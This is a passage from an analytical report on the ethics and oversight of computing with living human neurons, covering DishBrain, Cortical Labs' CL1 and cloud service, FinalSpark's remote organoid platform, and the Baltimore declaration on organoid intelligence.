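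Calling DishBrain "sentient" also matters for oversight. If any system that adapts to its inputs is sentient, sentience is useless as a trigger for review, because reviewers would have to examine every such system or ignore the word. A company that wanted light oversight would have done better to avoid the term.

### Glossaries, and the fear of a backlash

The two sides did agree that the field needs clearer language. In its reply, the DishBrain team suggested that papers include glossaries and that researchers eventually agree on standard definitions. The team followed up with a call for collaborators, *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024), co-written with Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova of the organoid intelligence programme, among others.

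A glossary takes little effort to write and would have helped here, but only for people who read beyond the title. Organoid researchers had already agreed on a set of names in 2022, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that everyone use them. But those names, such as "assembloid", classify tissue and wouldn't have settled whether a flat culture is sentient. The council wants a separate shared definition of sentience, which nobody has yet produced.

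Organoid researchers have a practical reason to care, because if the public comes to believe that laboratories are growing small minds, it may demand rules that also restrict ordinary medical research. ASHBi (2023), a research institute at Kyoto University, summarises an essay in which the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues give this warning and ask scientists, ethicists and the media to work together on accurate descriptions. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who co-wrote the November 2025 call for international oversight, told The New York Times (2025) that oversight should be based on what organoids are, not on what people fear or hope, and he pointed to start-ups making big claims about organoid computers.

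The Nuffield Council on Bioethics fears a similar outcome from a different cause. It thinks a lack of clear guardrails could allow worrying research, which would damage trust and lead to "knee-jerk" legislation. People who hold the first view tend to want more restrained press releases, while those who hold the second want guidance in place early. The two views are compatible, and DishBrain is a fair example of both problems. The backlash is still mostly a prediction, at least in Britain, where the council thought legislation premature more than three years after a leading journal printed "exhibit sentience" in a title.

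### The company's papers with ethicists

Cortical Labs began publishing on ethics before the dispute reached the journals. In 2022, Sawai and eight co-authors mapped the ethical issues of brain organoids and recommended precaution, given the uncertainty about consciousness. Kagan, Duc and colleagues disagreed in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, a commentary published online in March 2022. Two of the four worked for Cortical Labs and two at the University of Tasmania.

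The commentary separates sentience, as the company defines it, from consciousness. People with a condition called blindsight can react to things they see while reporting no experience of seeing them, so reacting to something doesn't prove experiencing it. The commentary also criticizes a proposed test that doctors can use to estimate whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The commentary argues that poking an ant nest might also produce a complex response, but nobody would conclude that the nest was conscious. The objection is a good one, and Milford and colleagues, who disagree with the company on much else, also think nobody would know how to interpret such a score for DishBrain.

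The commentary is weaker on precaution. It argues that restrictions without evidence of consciousness would delay medical research and prolong experiments on animals, which are far more complex than a dish of cells. That argument works for drug testing but not for computing, where the alternative to a chip with neurons is a chip without them, so using neurons spares no animals. The commentary also compares the most complex organoids to arthropods, and notes that most countries give arthropods little or no protection. Britain, though, recognised crabs, which are arthropods, as sentient in law that same year.

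The commentary rejects precaution partly by criticising integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system combines information. But Milford and colleagues point out that DishBrain's designers used the free energy principle, from which Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have developed an account of consciousness. Very roughly, feelings on this account are how a system registers that its free energy is rising or falling. DishBrain received random pulses because the theory predicts that they raise free energy. If the account is right, and a later system is complex enough to feel anything, training it this way could hurt it. Milford and colleagues think that DishBrain itself may well not be conscious but that refined versions "very possibly may be", so they recommend caution.

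The company could answer that a scientist can accept the free energy principle as a theory of learning without accepting the theory of consciousness Solms builds on it, and that a principle that applies to living systems in general can't by itself identify which of them feel. Still, the argument shows that refuting one theory of consciousness wasn't enough, particularly when a DishBrain author had worked on another.

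The second ethics paper was the 2023 one on "synthetic biological intelligence", which Kagan wrote with Sawai, the philosophers Christopher Gyngell and Julian Savulescu, and two others. Kagan presents it as a reconciliation. He told New Atlas that the company and some of his co-authors first made contact "in opposition", when the company wrote in to point out errors in a paper they had written "basically calling for prohibition". He said many in the field have since turned around completely. His account overstates both the opposition and the change of mind. The company's own commentary describes the earlier paper as proposing policies to regulate organoids, and only one of that paper's nine authors, Sawai, worked on the joint paper. Gyngell, Savulescu and Sawai also wrote the warning about misrepresentation that year, with a fourth author, so working with Kagan had not made them uncritical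 of hype.

In the joint paper, Kagan and colleagues prefer "anticipatory governance" to precaution. They say researchers should agree on terms, look for measurable signs of morally important states, consult the public, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. They also argue that existing measures of consciousness aren't suited to cells in a dish, and that better ones will probably come only from developing the technology further.

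They may well be right about that, since nobody can test a marker on systems that don't exist. But if restrictions have to wait for good markers, which in turn have to wait for more advanced systems, nothing slows the work at the point where a marker would first have been useful. A staged scheme would instead use a provisional trigger for restrictions and replace it when a better one turns up. The paper mentions goal-directed behaviour and learning as things to consider, but doesn't attach any consequence to them.

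### What came before the decisions

The dates show how much of this could have changed DishBrain.

| Date | Step | Who could have stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, judging by the approval number | A committee approves the mouse work | The committee, as far as the mice were concerned |
| By December 2021 | The team trains human neurons and releases a preprint with "sentience" in the title | The cell supplier, through its contracts; the paper names nobody else |
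| March 2022 | The company publishes its first ethics commentary | Nobody; the core results were already public |
| October 2022 | *Neuron* publishes the paper | The editors and referees, on the science and the wording |
| March 2023 | Critics object and the team replies | Nobody; the paper was out |
| 2023 | The company publishes the joint ethics paper | Cortical Labs, for its later products |

Only the first row is an ethics review in the usual sense, by a committee that could refuse approval or attach conditions in advance. The 2022 article is commentary in support of the company's position. The joint paper is closer to advice. It came too late to influence DishBrain, but it could still have influenced the sale of the CL1, which began much later. By the time the paper was published, though, Cortical Labs had working prototypes and plans for a cloud service, and Monash had announced military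 funding to develop the technology, according to New Atlas. Kagan told New Atlas that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough".

Cortical Labs deserves some credit for publishing its ethical arguments, which few start-ups do and which allowed Milford and colleagues to criticise them in detail. The joint paper also declared Kagan's patents and shares, whereas the 2022 commentary had declared only that he and a co-author worked for the company. Light review is also easy to defend given the facts at the time. DishBrain was a thin layer of cells that the company compared in complexity to Hydrozoa, relatives of jellyfish, and even its ethicist critics did not claim that it could suffer. A committee whose remit included the cultures would very probably have approved the experiment.

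It might also have asked why the title needed the word "sentience", what the parents had signed, and what result would make the team stop. Those questions would have taken an afternoon in 2019. The ethicists who later raised some of them could not require an answer, and Cortical Labs was free to ignore their advice when it turned the prototypes into a product.

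## The CL1, a computer sold with living neurons

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, just under two and a half years after the DishBrain paper. The CL1 is a box containing a chip with human neurons on it, the equipment that keeps them alive, and a computer for running experiments on them. The chip is much simpler than DishBrain's, with 59 electrodes instead of about 26,000, on a flat surface that Brett Kagan described as "basically just metal and glass", according to Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*.

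Kagan said the change was made because researchers couldn't see the cells on the old, opaque chip, and because electric charge built up wherever the chip stimulated them, which harms cells over time. The CL1 draws out as much current as it puts in. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a pulse, in which 2 microamps flow one way for 200 microseconds, then the other way for just as long. With so few electrodes, the user gets a coarser picture of the neurons' activity, but the cells should stay healthier.

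Pumps circulate fluid past the cells, filters remove their waste, and the unit controls the temperature and the mix of gases. The neurons last up to six months. At launch, the CL1 was expected to cost about US$35,000, less than half the price of the nearest comparable equipment (around €80,000).

### How many neurons, and of what kind

News reports say the CL1 has either 200,000 or 800,000 neurons. Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, for example, gives the larger figure. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains the difference: the culture in Cortical Labs' best-known demonstration had 200,000 neurons, while a unit can hold about 800,000. Alon Loeffler, a scientist at the company, also gives the smaller number in its own video. The product page gives no number. A rule based on neuron counts would have to specify whether it meant a unit's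 capacity or the cells actually in it, which would have to be counted.

The types of cell may matter more than the number of cells. Kagan described two ways the company can make neurons from iPSCs. Adding small molecules that imitate those in a fetus's developing brain produces a mixture of cell types that is hard to identify fully. Switching on chosen genes produces a nearly pure culture of one type, which Kagan finds limiting because a real brain contains many types.

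Kagan's longer-term aim is a "Minimal Viable Brain", the smallest set of biological parts that can process information flexibly. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this with about 302 neurons, and he wonders whether 30 well-chosen ones might be enough. By launch, the company was already adding more cell types to its cultures. A university that approved work on a simple culture in 2025 could therefore later receive a more brain-like one under the same product name.

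### Renting neurons by the week

The CL1's software is meant for people who have never worked with neurons. Hogan and colleagues, all from Cortical Labs, say users can send a pulse to the cells with a few lines of Python, a common programming language. The pulse starts about a tenth of a millisecond later. A program can check for spikes and respond to them up to 25,000 times a second, whereas DishBrain took about 5 milliseconds to respond. The engineers promise that pulses will arrive in the right order and at the right time, but not that the neurons will respond in any particular way. Users can also test their code on a simulator without cells.

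Hogan and colleagues say that the technology needs three things: "Ethical, scalable, and specific neural cells", suitable hardware, and software. They think growing neurons from stem cells is one way to meet the first need. On that view, whether the cells are ethical seems to depend on where they come from, not on what users do to them.

Customers can rent time on the company's machines through Cortical Cloud instead of buying one. The price in 2025 was US$300 a week, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Customers send in code remotely, and the company looks after the neurons. Kagan said at the launch that the service was open to "anyone, any house".

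In 2023 he told New Atlas that people had asked whether the neurons could play music, test for epilepsy or mine Bitcoin. He said the company supported some requests more than others, but wanted people to be able to investigate even ideas it thought "a bit out there".

### Who played Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. The neurons played badly, and their character died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had built the system at a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University. In an interview, *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games* (2026), a Cortical Labs scientist said the project "wasn't a rigorous scientific experiment" but a way to see what newcomers could do with the company's tools.

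Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the notes that accompany his code, explains how the system works.

1. The game runs on an ordinary computer. A program called the encoder receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls.
2. The encoder chooses which electrodes to use, and how often and how strongly they should pulse. The CL1 delivers those pulses.
3. The neurons fire, and the CL1 sends back the number of spikes.
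4. A second program, the decoder, converts the spike counts into moves and shots.
5. A standard learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the encoder and decoder to earn more reward in the game. The neurons also receive feedback pulses that depend on the reward.

In DishBrain, a fixed rule turned the ball's position into pulses. Here the encoder learns what to send. It can't calculate in advance how the neurons will react, so it tries different pulses and makes the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version of this method, the encoder's settings θ move in the direction

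A · ∇ log π(s|x)

where π(s|x) is the probability of choosing stimulation *s* in game state *x*, the symbol ∇ gives the direction in which θ raises that log-probability fastest, and A measures how much better than expected things turned out. If A is negative, the encoder becomes less likely to choose that stimulation again. So the encoder, the decoder and the neurons could all be learning, and better play doesn't reveal which of them is responsible.

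Cole argues that the neurons are learning. The decoder used in the video was too simple to produce a strategy on its own, since each action was a weighted sum of spike counts. When Cole replaced the spikes with zeros or random numbers, the system learned nothing. In another test, he froze the encoder and the reward still improved.

The first of these tests is weak evidence that the neurons themselves learn. The decoder gets information about the game only through the spikes, so replacing them cuts it off from the encoder. The system would then stop learning even if the neurons had only been passing signals along. Freezing the encoder is a better test, but Cole gives no figures for it and doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder, which by default can keep changing.

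Cole remarked that an optional, more complex decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to choose the moves itself, and thought that random spikes from the simulator might be the cause. Brian Buntz, a journalist who looked through the code, emphasized this remark in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (2026), but Cole was not describing the decoder used in the video.

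Buntz then ran the code 601 times without neurons, as he reports in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026). On his main computer, 27% of games with the signal intact passed a modest score, compared with 7% when he replaced the signal with noise and 8% when he silenced it. The player never killed anything, and results varied a lot with the random starting conditions. Buntz concludes that the decoder wasn't playing alone, and that only a test with living cells could show whether neurons learn.

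His results also weaken Cole's first argument. The gap between an intact signal and a scrambled one appeared with no neurons present, so the same gap on a real CL1 is poor evidence that neurons are learning. It is also unclear what useful signal Buntz removed, because Cole describes the simulator's spikes as random.

Scientific American reports that the neurons and algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone. If that holds up, the cells contributed something, but they may not have learned. Living networks transform their input in complicated ways that can make a signal easier for software to sort, as in the Braille experiment. Testing for learning would require freezing both the encoder and the decoder and adding a control that DishBrain also lacked, in which the feedback pulses are unrelated to the culture's play.

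The Doom demonstration is weaker evidence of learning by neurons than DishBrain's Pong experiment, even though Doom is a much harder game. Reviewers who judged projects by the difficulty of their tasks would wrongly treat it as the stronger evidence.

### Racks in Melbourne and Singapore

At the launch in 2025, the company planned to have four stacks of 30 units, 120 in total, running by the end of the year. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* gives the same total for the prototype data centre unveiled in March 2026. Some of those units may not have been running yet, since NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips* reported that the site "will house" 120.

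The Singapore project began the same month. DayOne, a data centre company based in Singapore, agreed to provide money and advice, and the medical school of the National University of Singapore agreed to host the first machines. On 6 August 2026 the partners showed a rack of 20 CL1s to more than 80 guests at the university's Life Sciences Institute. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it the first "independently operated" rack of its kind. Rickie Patani, a professor of neuroscience at the university, supervises the cell culture.

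The university's announcement describes the technology as using "brain-like organoids", although the CL1 grows its neurons on a flat array. This mistake could matter if a country writes rules for organoids and a company has to say whether its product contains any.

The partners present the project mainly as a way to save electricity. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* cites company figures of roughly 25 watts for a single CL1 and up to a kilowatt for a full rack. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder and chief executive, told a reporter that a unit uses less power than a handheld calculator, which is hard to reconcile with the 25-watt figure. A machine's power use also means little without a measure of the useful work it does. The Doom system also needed an ordinary computer to run the game, the encoder and the decoder.

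In the next stage, the partners plan to move from the university to one of DayOne's commercial data centres, where they are considering up to 1,000 units. Chong told Information Age he hoped the larger centre would start to take shape around September 2026.

### Who can check what

Review of the cells starts with the donor. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A clump of human brain cells on a computer chip*, the neurons that played Doom were largely made from Chong's own cells, not taken from his brain. He probably understood the commercial plans better than most donors could, so his consent is a clear improvement on that of the parents whose newborns' cells were used in DishBrain. But it covers only neurons made from his cells. The company's product page and Refractor's launch report don't name a committee that approved the collection of cells for the CL1, or give the wording of any consent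 form.

Cortical Labs grows its cells in a laboratory rated Physical Containment Level 2. This biosafety grade covers the containment of biological material but doesn't cover what donors agreed to or what the neurons might experience. Australian states restrict trade in human tissue through their own tissue acts, and Singapore does so through its Human Biomedical Research Act 2015. How these laws affect the CL1 depends on how they treat neurons grown from a reprogrammed cell line, which the partners don't discuss in their announcements.

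The main document at the point of sale is Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement*, which allows use only for research and education, and more narrowly for "exploring intelligence in biological cells". Customers may not use the CL1 for unlawful or unethical purposes, such as autonomous weapons. They must follow the law and relevant ethical standards, including those on the "ethical treatment of biological materials". If they break the terms, Cortical Labs can end the licence and require them to return or destroy what it supplied.

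The company could enforce these limits, but the agreement doesn't define "unethical", and buyers don't have to show that an ethics committee has approved their project. They also don't have to report surprising results, such as activity that might be a sign of feeling. Cortical Labs decides whether to act on a breach, although it earns money from the customer. A dispute would go to private arbitration in Melbourne.

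The permitted uses also fit poorly with the company's advertising. Cortical Labs promotes its cloud service for industries "from customer service to security protocols and beyond". At the Singapore launch, Chong listed drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible applications. The terms might allow research into any of these, but running a bank's fraud checks on neurons would be neither research nor education, so Cortical Labs would have to change the terms or agree separate ones.

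A university that buys a CL1 may send the project to its ethics committee. The outcome could vary a lot between universities, because some committees might treat the work as routine use of an existing cell line. A private company may have no ethics committee. Either could use the machine's records to check what had happened to a culture. According to Hogan and colleagues, the CL1 can save every detected spike and every pulse, along with the cell batch and the project.

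Cloud users are likely to get the weakest review, because they never handle any tissue and may not belong to an institution. The licence probably covers them, since it applies to anyone "installing, accessing, or using" the system and the company doesn't appear to publish separate terms for the cloud. For users without an institution, only Cortical Labs is in a position to review experiments before they run, and it has not said publicly whether it does.

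Cole's code includes settings that a review could examine. The strength of the "negative" feedback is a number in a settings file, which the user can change up to a cap. Other settings make the pulses stronger when the game goes unexpectedly badly. This is very probably harmless with today's cultures, but if a later culture could feel anything, a remote user might be choosing how it was punished.

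In Singapore, DayOne said in March that the partners would "identify governance, biosafety and compliance frameworks". The university's August announcement doesn't name any framework they chose, or an ethics committee that approved the rack. A committee may well have approved it, since large universities have review boards and a press release about a new computer wouldn't necessarily list approvals. But neither announcement records who reviewed the project or what they asked.

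The planned move out of the university could make this worse, because a university committee can oversee machines in a university laboratory but may have no say over a commercial data centre. A thousand units might then receive less ethics review than the first twenty. DayOne says the expansion depends on "technical validation and regulatory approvals", but doesn't specify which approvals.

### The company's case, and the fear of a race to the bottom

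Cortical Labs said at the launch that the CL1 would need "numerous regulatory approvals", depending on "location and specific use cases". It named health agencies, bioethics committees and bodies that oversee biotechnology or medical devices as possible regulators. The rules do vary in this way, and a hospital in one country faces different ones from a hobbyist in another. But buyers must still find out which rules apply to them, and some may face very few.

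The statement seems to clash with Kagan's remark that "no one can regulate this yet", made in a 2023 interview with New Atlas, well over a year before the launch. Critics have since treated the remark as an excuse for selling first. Kagan was trying to prevent the impression that "science is running amok", and he added that the company's goal was to understand the technology so that people could have confidence in the research. The two statements are compatible if he meant that existing rules deal with matters such as safety and medical use, but nobody knows how to write a rule about consciousness in a dish. However, in the same interview he described a cloud service as the company's earliest product, so the company never intended to wait for that understanding before selling.

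Kagan also told New Atlas that he wanted a "very tiered approach", which resembles staged review. People would first agree on terms and markers, then decide what to do about any system that showed signs of consciousness. He thought it very unlikely that these systems would become conscious. Even if they did, he said, a goal such as curing dementia might justify testing on them, since people already experiment on animals that he believes have some consciousness. That argument is reasonable for medicine but doesn't extend to fraud detection. He also didn't name a finding that would make the company stop selling the CL1.

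Some critics want a moratorium on using living neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure, but would allow research to continue. They expect competition to push standards down, because companies that took precautions would have higher costs and firms could move to countries with weak rules. They compare this with factory farming, where concern for animals has done little to stop a profitable industry. They also think investment will make it harder to change course, because each new data centre depends on the assumption that the neurons don't matter morally, and giving up that assumption becomes more expensive as the systems grow more complex.

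The race is still speculative, because very few companies sell access to living neurons and demand for them as computers is unproven. The argument about investment is stronger because it doesn't depend on competitors. Cortical Labs would have a financial reason to doubt evidence that its product could suffer, and it does much of the research on possible markers itself. Kagan told New Atlas that the company had examined criticality, the balanced state of activity that appeared in DishBrain during play, and found that it was "absolutely, clearly not" a marker of consciousness. He may well be right, but a buyer or regulator would also want independent confirmation.

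The company's main reply is that its cultures are simple. Kagan told Scientific American that the Doom system is not "anything even as complex as an insect", and that asking whether the neurons like the game is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function. Critics who want a moratorium largely accept this about current systems and don't regard them as sentience candidates. They worry about what the company will build next, and the search for a minimal viable brain gives them some reason to worry.

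The other reply is that the CL1 can replace animals. On its website, the company calls it "an ethically superior alternative to animal testing". Kagan was more careful at the launch, saying animal tests were still necessary but neurons could replace them in many cases. He also says neurons respond very differently to drugs when playing a game than when idle. If so, games have a medical use, and a rule that restricted training but exempted drug tests would be hard to apply.

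None of this requires a thousand units in a commercial data centre. Cortical Labs' licence already limits the CL1 to research and education, which is close to what the critics are asking for, but the company wrote that limit and can waive it for any customer.

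## FinalSpark's Neuroplatform, organoids used over the internet

FinalSpark's Neuroplatform lets customers experiment over the internet on living neurons kept in a laboratory in Vevey, Switzerland. The service is similar to Cortical Cloud but uses organoids instead of flat cultures. FinalSpark's founders, Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter, first tried to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks. Spichak (2026) reports in *Biocomputing* that they turned to living neurons because progress was slow and the software used so much energy. They opened the platform to outside researchers in 2023.

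### Half a millimetre of forebrain

FinalSpark starts with neural stem cells derived from an iPSC line. Staff multiply them, shake them gently until they clump into balls, and add growth factors that turn the cells into neurons and support cells. The organoids are ready at about 12 weeks. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), all from FinalSpark, describe the method in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*.

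Each organoid is about half a millimetre across, and its gene activity resembles that of the forebrain, which includes the cortex. *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that each has about 10,000 neurons. The flat culture that played Doom had twenty times as many, so a rule that treated every organoid as more advanced than every flat culture would be hard to defend in this case.

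The platform has four multielectrode arrays. Each carries four organoids, and each organoid sits on eight electrodes. Nutrient fluid flows beneath a porous membrane under the tissue, and a thin film of the fluid covers the top of the tissue.

Users write a few lines of Python to choose the electrodes and set the number, length and strength (0.1 to 20 microamps) of the pulses. The electrodes measure voltage 30,000 times a second, and the software records a possible spike when the voltage exceeds six times the electrode's recent noise level. Users can also run closed loops, although in 2024 the platform could run them on only one organoid at a time.

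The platform can also deliver chemical signals, which DishBrain didn't use. Staff add "caged" dopamine to the fluid, attached to another molecule that keeps it inactive until a flash of ultraviolet light releases it. Jordan and colleagues used this as a reward. Over five hours, their program stimulated an organoid 240 times and released dopamine when the pulses produced more spikes. The response generally grew, but the team says a single experiment can't establish that the closed loop was the cause.

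Another demonstration concerned memory. The team computed a "centre of activity" for each half-second of recording:

C = Σ Fₖ·(Xₖ, Yₖ) / Σ Fₖ

Here Fₖ is the number of spikes at electrode *k*, and (Xₖ, Yₖ) is that electrode's position, so C lies closest to the busiest electrodes. The centre moved after rapid pulses at one electrode, and a simple classifier distinguished recordings made before the pulses from those made after with 95.5% accuracy. Jordan and colleagues interpret such shifts as a sign that an organoid can store information. However, they describe no comparison run without the pulses, and an organoid's activity also changes on its own.

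The first organoids on the arrays lasted only a few hours. Improvements to the fluid system have extended that to 100 days at best, while organoids left in the shaker can live for years. Staff replace all the organoids on an array together, which takes about an hour. By spring 2024 they had done so more than 250 times and had used over 1,000 organoids. The recordings then filled 18 terabytes, and FinalSpark now reports over 30 in *INSTANT ACCESS TO HUMAN NEURONS*.

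Users therefore have to keep track of which organoid they are working on. In its *Good Practices Checklist for Using the NeuroPlatform*, FinalSpark advises them to note the organoid's age and identification code, wait out its unstable first hours, and repeat experiments on other organoids. It also recommends breaks between periods of intense stimulation, because fatigue could distort the results. This advice is scientifically sensible, but the checklist has no item on an experiment's purpose or ethics.

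### Who uses it, and on what terms

Thirty-six academic groups proposed projects in 2023, and FinalSpark selected eight. A group at Exeter wanted to store patterns of spikes in an organoid and retrieve them. One at Bath planned to use active inference to study how neurons learn in a virtual world. FinalSpark said in a press release that it had given nine institutions free access "for Research Use Only". Other academics could rent access for US$500 a month, according to Tyson's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month*.

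FinalSpark now offers two subscriptions and doesn't list prices for either. The shared plan gives one user access to four shared organoids, while the dedicated plan gives a customer sole use of four organoids at any hour. The company advertises "instant access", but newcomers have to apply, and it doesn't explain on its subscription page what applicants must disclose or why it might turn them down.

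Both private companies and universities use the platform. In a testimonial on the same page, a user from an organisation called Hodoo describes presenting "Korea's first virtual baby simulation project", but says the results from outside research material were limited. A donor who agreed to research on a skin sample is unlikely to have expected it to be used for a project like this.

If pulses leave a lasting change in an organoid, as Jordan and colleagues believe, each customer's experiments affect those of later customers who use the same organoid. Ethics committees could approve every project separately without anyone considering the total stimulation that one organoid receives.

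FinalSpark has also connected the platform to a large language model that can run experiments for researchers. Jordan told Spichak that the quality of the work was similar to what people would have achieved with the same tools. A committee reviewing such a project would need to ask what limits apply to the model, because the researcher may not choose each pulse.

FinalSpark has run a public demonstration in which a human brain organoid steered a virtual butterfly on a website. Visitors had to give an email address. In its *Terms of Use*, the company promises to protect visitors' personal data under Swiss law and allows them only personal, non-commercial use, but the terms contain no rule about how to treat the organoid.

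### Reading Braille from Bristol

A University of Bristol group was one of the eight selected in 2023. Its project became the Braille experiment, which FinalSpark announced in December 2025 as the *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User*. Adam (2025) reports in *The computers that run on human brain cells* that Benjamin Ward-Cherrier, who led the group, rents time on the organoids and hopes to understand intelligence by building up from small, simple versions of the brain.

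Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) give the full method in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*. They did all the stimulation and recording remotely on the Neuroplatform, but collected the touch data themselves. They first measured how organoids react to different pulses. In one of these tests, they repeated 15 settings 100 times on each of eight electrodes, for a total of 12,000 rounds of stimulation. The main experiment then had four steps.

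1. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters, ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings.
2. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode. The amount of activity in a region set the number of pulses, and its duration set their length. The time of peak activity set the delay before the first pulse, and the variation in activity set the current.
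3. The organoid received one pattern a second, so a full set took about 22 minutes. The platform counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second after each pattern.
4. A support vector machine, a standard program for sorting data into categories, learned to match the eight spike counts to letters.

Guessing would give the right letter about 4% of the time. The 61% accuracy with one organoid is an average of results between 57% and 67%, and the 83% accuracy came from combining the spike counts of three organoids.

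The team also gave the same classifier the stimulation patterns directly, without an organoid, and it reached 82% accuracy. The letters were therefore already easy to tell apart from the patterns alone. One organoid lost some of that information, while three together preserved about as much as the classifier could use.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still help when the data are noisy. They corrupted half the channels in four different ways.

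| Noise added | Accuracy from the stimulation patterns | Accuracy from three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian (bell-curve) noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing values | 59% | 72% |
| Outliers | 65% | 68% |

The advantage looks large in places, but the team added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the test can't show that living tissue handles noisy input well. The three organoids also provide three readings of each letter, while the stimulation pattern provides only one. A fairer comparison would give the classifier three copies of the pattern, each with its own noise.

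The organoids received no feedback on their performance, and Liu told Ferreira that the aim had never been to prove that they could read Braille as people do. The paper likewise presents the work as a study of encoding and decoding, not learning. But FinalSpark's announcement described the study as exploring whether organoids "can learn to recognise tactile information". A committee that relied on the announcement would wrongly think the experiment had tested learning.

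### Three countries and no single reviewer

FinalSpark used an iPSC line from ThermoFisher, an American supplier, for its 2024 paper. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, a reporter who visited the laboratory in 2025 wrote that the company buys stem cells from a clinic in Japan and that the donors are anonymous. The company may have changed suppliers or used both. In either case, a British group can experiment remotely on cells that are kept in Switzerland and came from a third country.

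Nobody can ask anonymous donors about a new use, so whether they consented to it depends on what they first signed. The law professor Henry Greely argues in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that particularly controversial work needs "something more than just a blanket consent".

On the Swiss side, Jordan and colleagues state that local law and institutional rules required no ethical approval because "only commercially available established cell lines were used". They don't name the law. Switzerland's Human Research Act excludes anonymised biological material, and its Stem Cell Research Act deals with cells from embryos, so the exemption is plausible. But their reason concerns only the source of the cells, so it would apply equally whether an organoid sat in a shaker or received dopamine for firing more.

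DishBrain's approvals also concerned the source of the cells, but the same team grew the neurons and designed the game, so one committee could have questioned it about both. With the Neuroplatform, that knowledge is split among three parties. The supplier knows what the donor signed but not what customers will do with the cells. FinalSpark knows the condition of the tissue and holds the recordings, while each research group keeps its code in a private section of the system. The experimenters know what they are trying to do but never handle the organoid.

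A university committee could easily miss a project like the Bristol team's, which needed no animals or patients and used living tissue in another country. If a form asked whether the researchers would store human tissue on the premises, they could truthfully answer "no". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics offers a partial remedy in its *Neural organoids Report Recommendations*. It wants British academic and commercial institutions to set a requirement for all projects involving the "development and use" of neural organoids. The word "use" matters because it could include a robotics group that only sends in code. The requirement wouldn't apply to a customer in Korea or someone with no institution.

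Checking an experiment afterwards would also be difficult. FinalSpark warns users that correct use of the stimulation settings is "hard to confirm post-experiment" and tells them to keep their own records. The platform records the neurons' activity around the clock, but a reviewer might have to rely on the experimenter's notes to learn exactly what caused it.

Spichak reports that FinalSpark works with bioethicists on responsible use, but the article doesn't name them or describe their role. They could be reviewing applications or giving occasional general advice. An outsider can't count their involvement as review without knowing whether they can refuse or change an experiment.

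There is a reasonable case for leaving the current arrangement as it is for now. The organoids are tiny, the Braille experiment lasted minutes per set of letters, and a committee would probably have approved it quickly. Remote access also lets groups without a cell laboratory try an idea on tissue that specialists look after. Sending every change of pulse length to committees in two countries would take far more effort than the risk seems to justify.

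A single check by the host would take much less work. FinalSpark is the only party involved in every experiment on the platform, so it could ask applicants for their purpose, local approval and any plans to use chemical rewards. It could also set limits on stimulation for all users at once, which no university can do. The company would be judging its own customers, so an outside committee should at least see the more unusual applications. FinalSpark already read 36 proposals in 2023, when it had too few organoids to meet demand. As it adds capacity, it will have less commercial reason to read proposals.

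## Embedded ethics in the organoid intelligence programme

The academics who coined the term "organoid intelligence" planned for ethics before they had a working system. Cortical Labs, by contrast, trained its neurons before it published anything on ethics, and FinalSpark concluded that it needed no ethical approval. The academics chose embedded ethics, in which ethicists work inside a research team from the start instead of judging a finished proposal from outside. Many of these academics work at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, including their best-known advocate, Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist who runs the university's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing.

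### A workshop and a declaration

The programme went public at an online workshop in February 2022. Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues (2023), in *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, report that Hartung's team had spent two years developing the idea along four tracks: ethics, organoids, electrical recording and data analysis. Participants received a draft of the research plan before the meeting. Frontiers, a scientific publisher, helped pay for the event, and its chief executive editor opened it by explaining how a new flagship journal would publicise the plan. The workshop therefore launched the programme as well as debating it, although ethicists gave talks alongside the engineers.

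A year later the participants published a joint statement, *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023), which calls on scientists to explore computing with brain organoids while addressing the ethical implications. Two of the 43 authors list a bioethics institute or a philosophy programme as their affiliation. The authors also include Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and two employees of AxoSim, which licenses a Johns Hopkins patent on making brain organoids. Hartung is an inventor on that patent and receives a share of the royalties. The authors disclose these ties, but some of the people promising to watch for ethical problems still had a financial stake in the field.

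The authors use surprisingly firm language about consciousness. They say scientists must be alert to any possibility that organoids could develop aspects of it, and must "mitigate and safeguard against this". Taken literally, that is a promise to prevent consciousness, not only to study it. But the authors don't say what would count as a sign of consciousness or what a laboratory should do if it saw one, and leave both questions to "stringent, ongoing discussions".

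### From 100,000 cells to ten million

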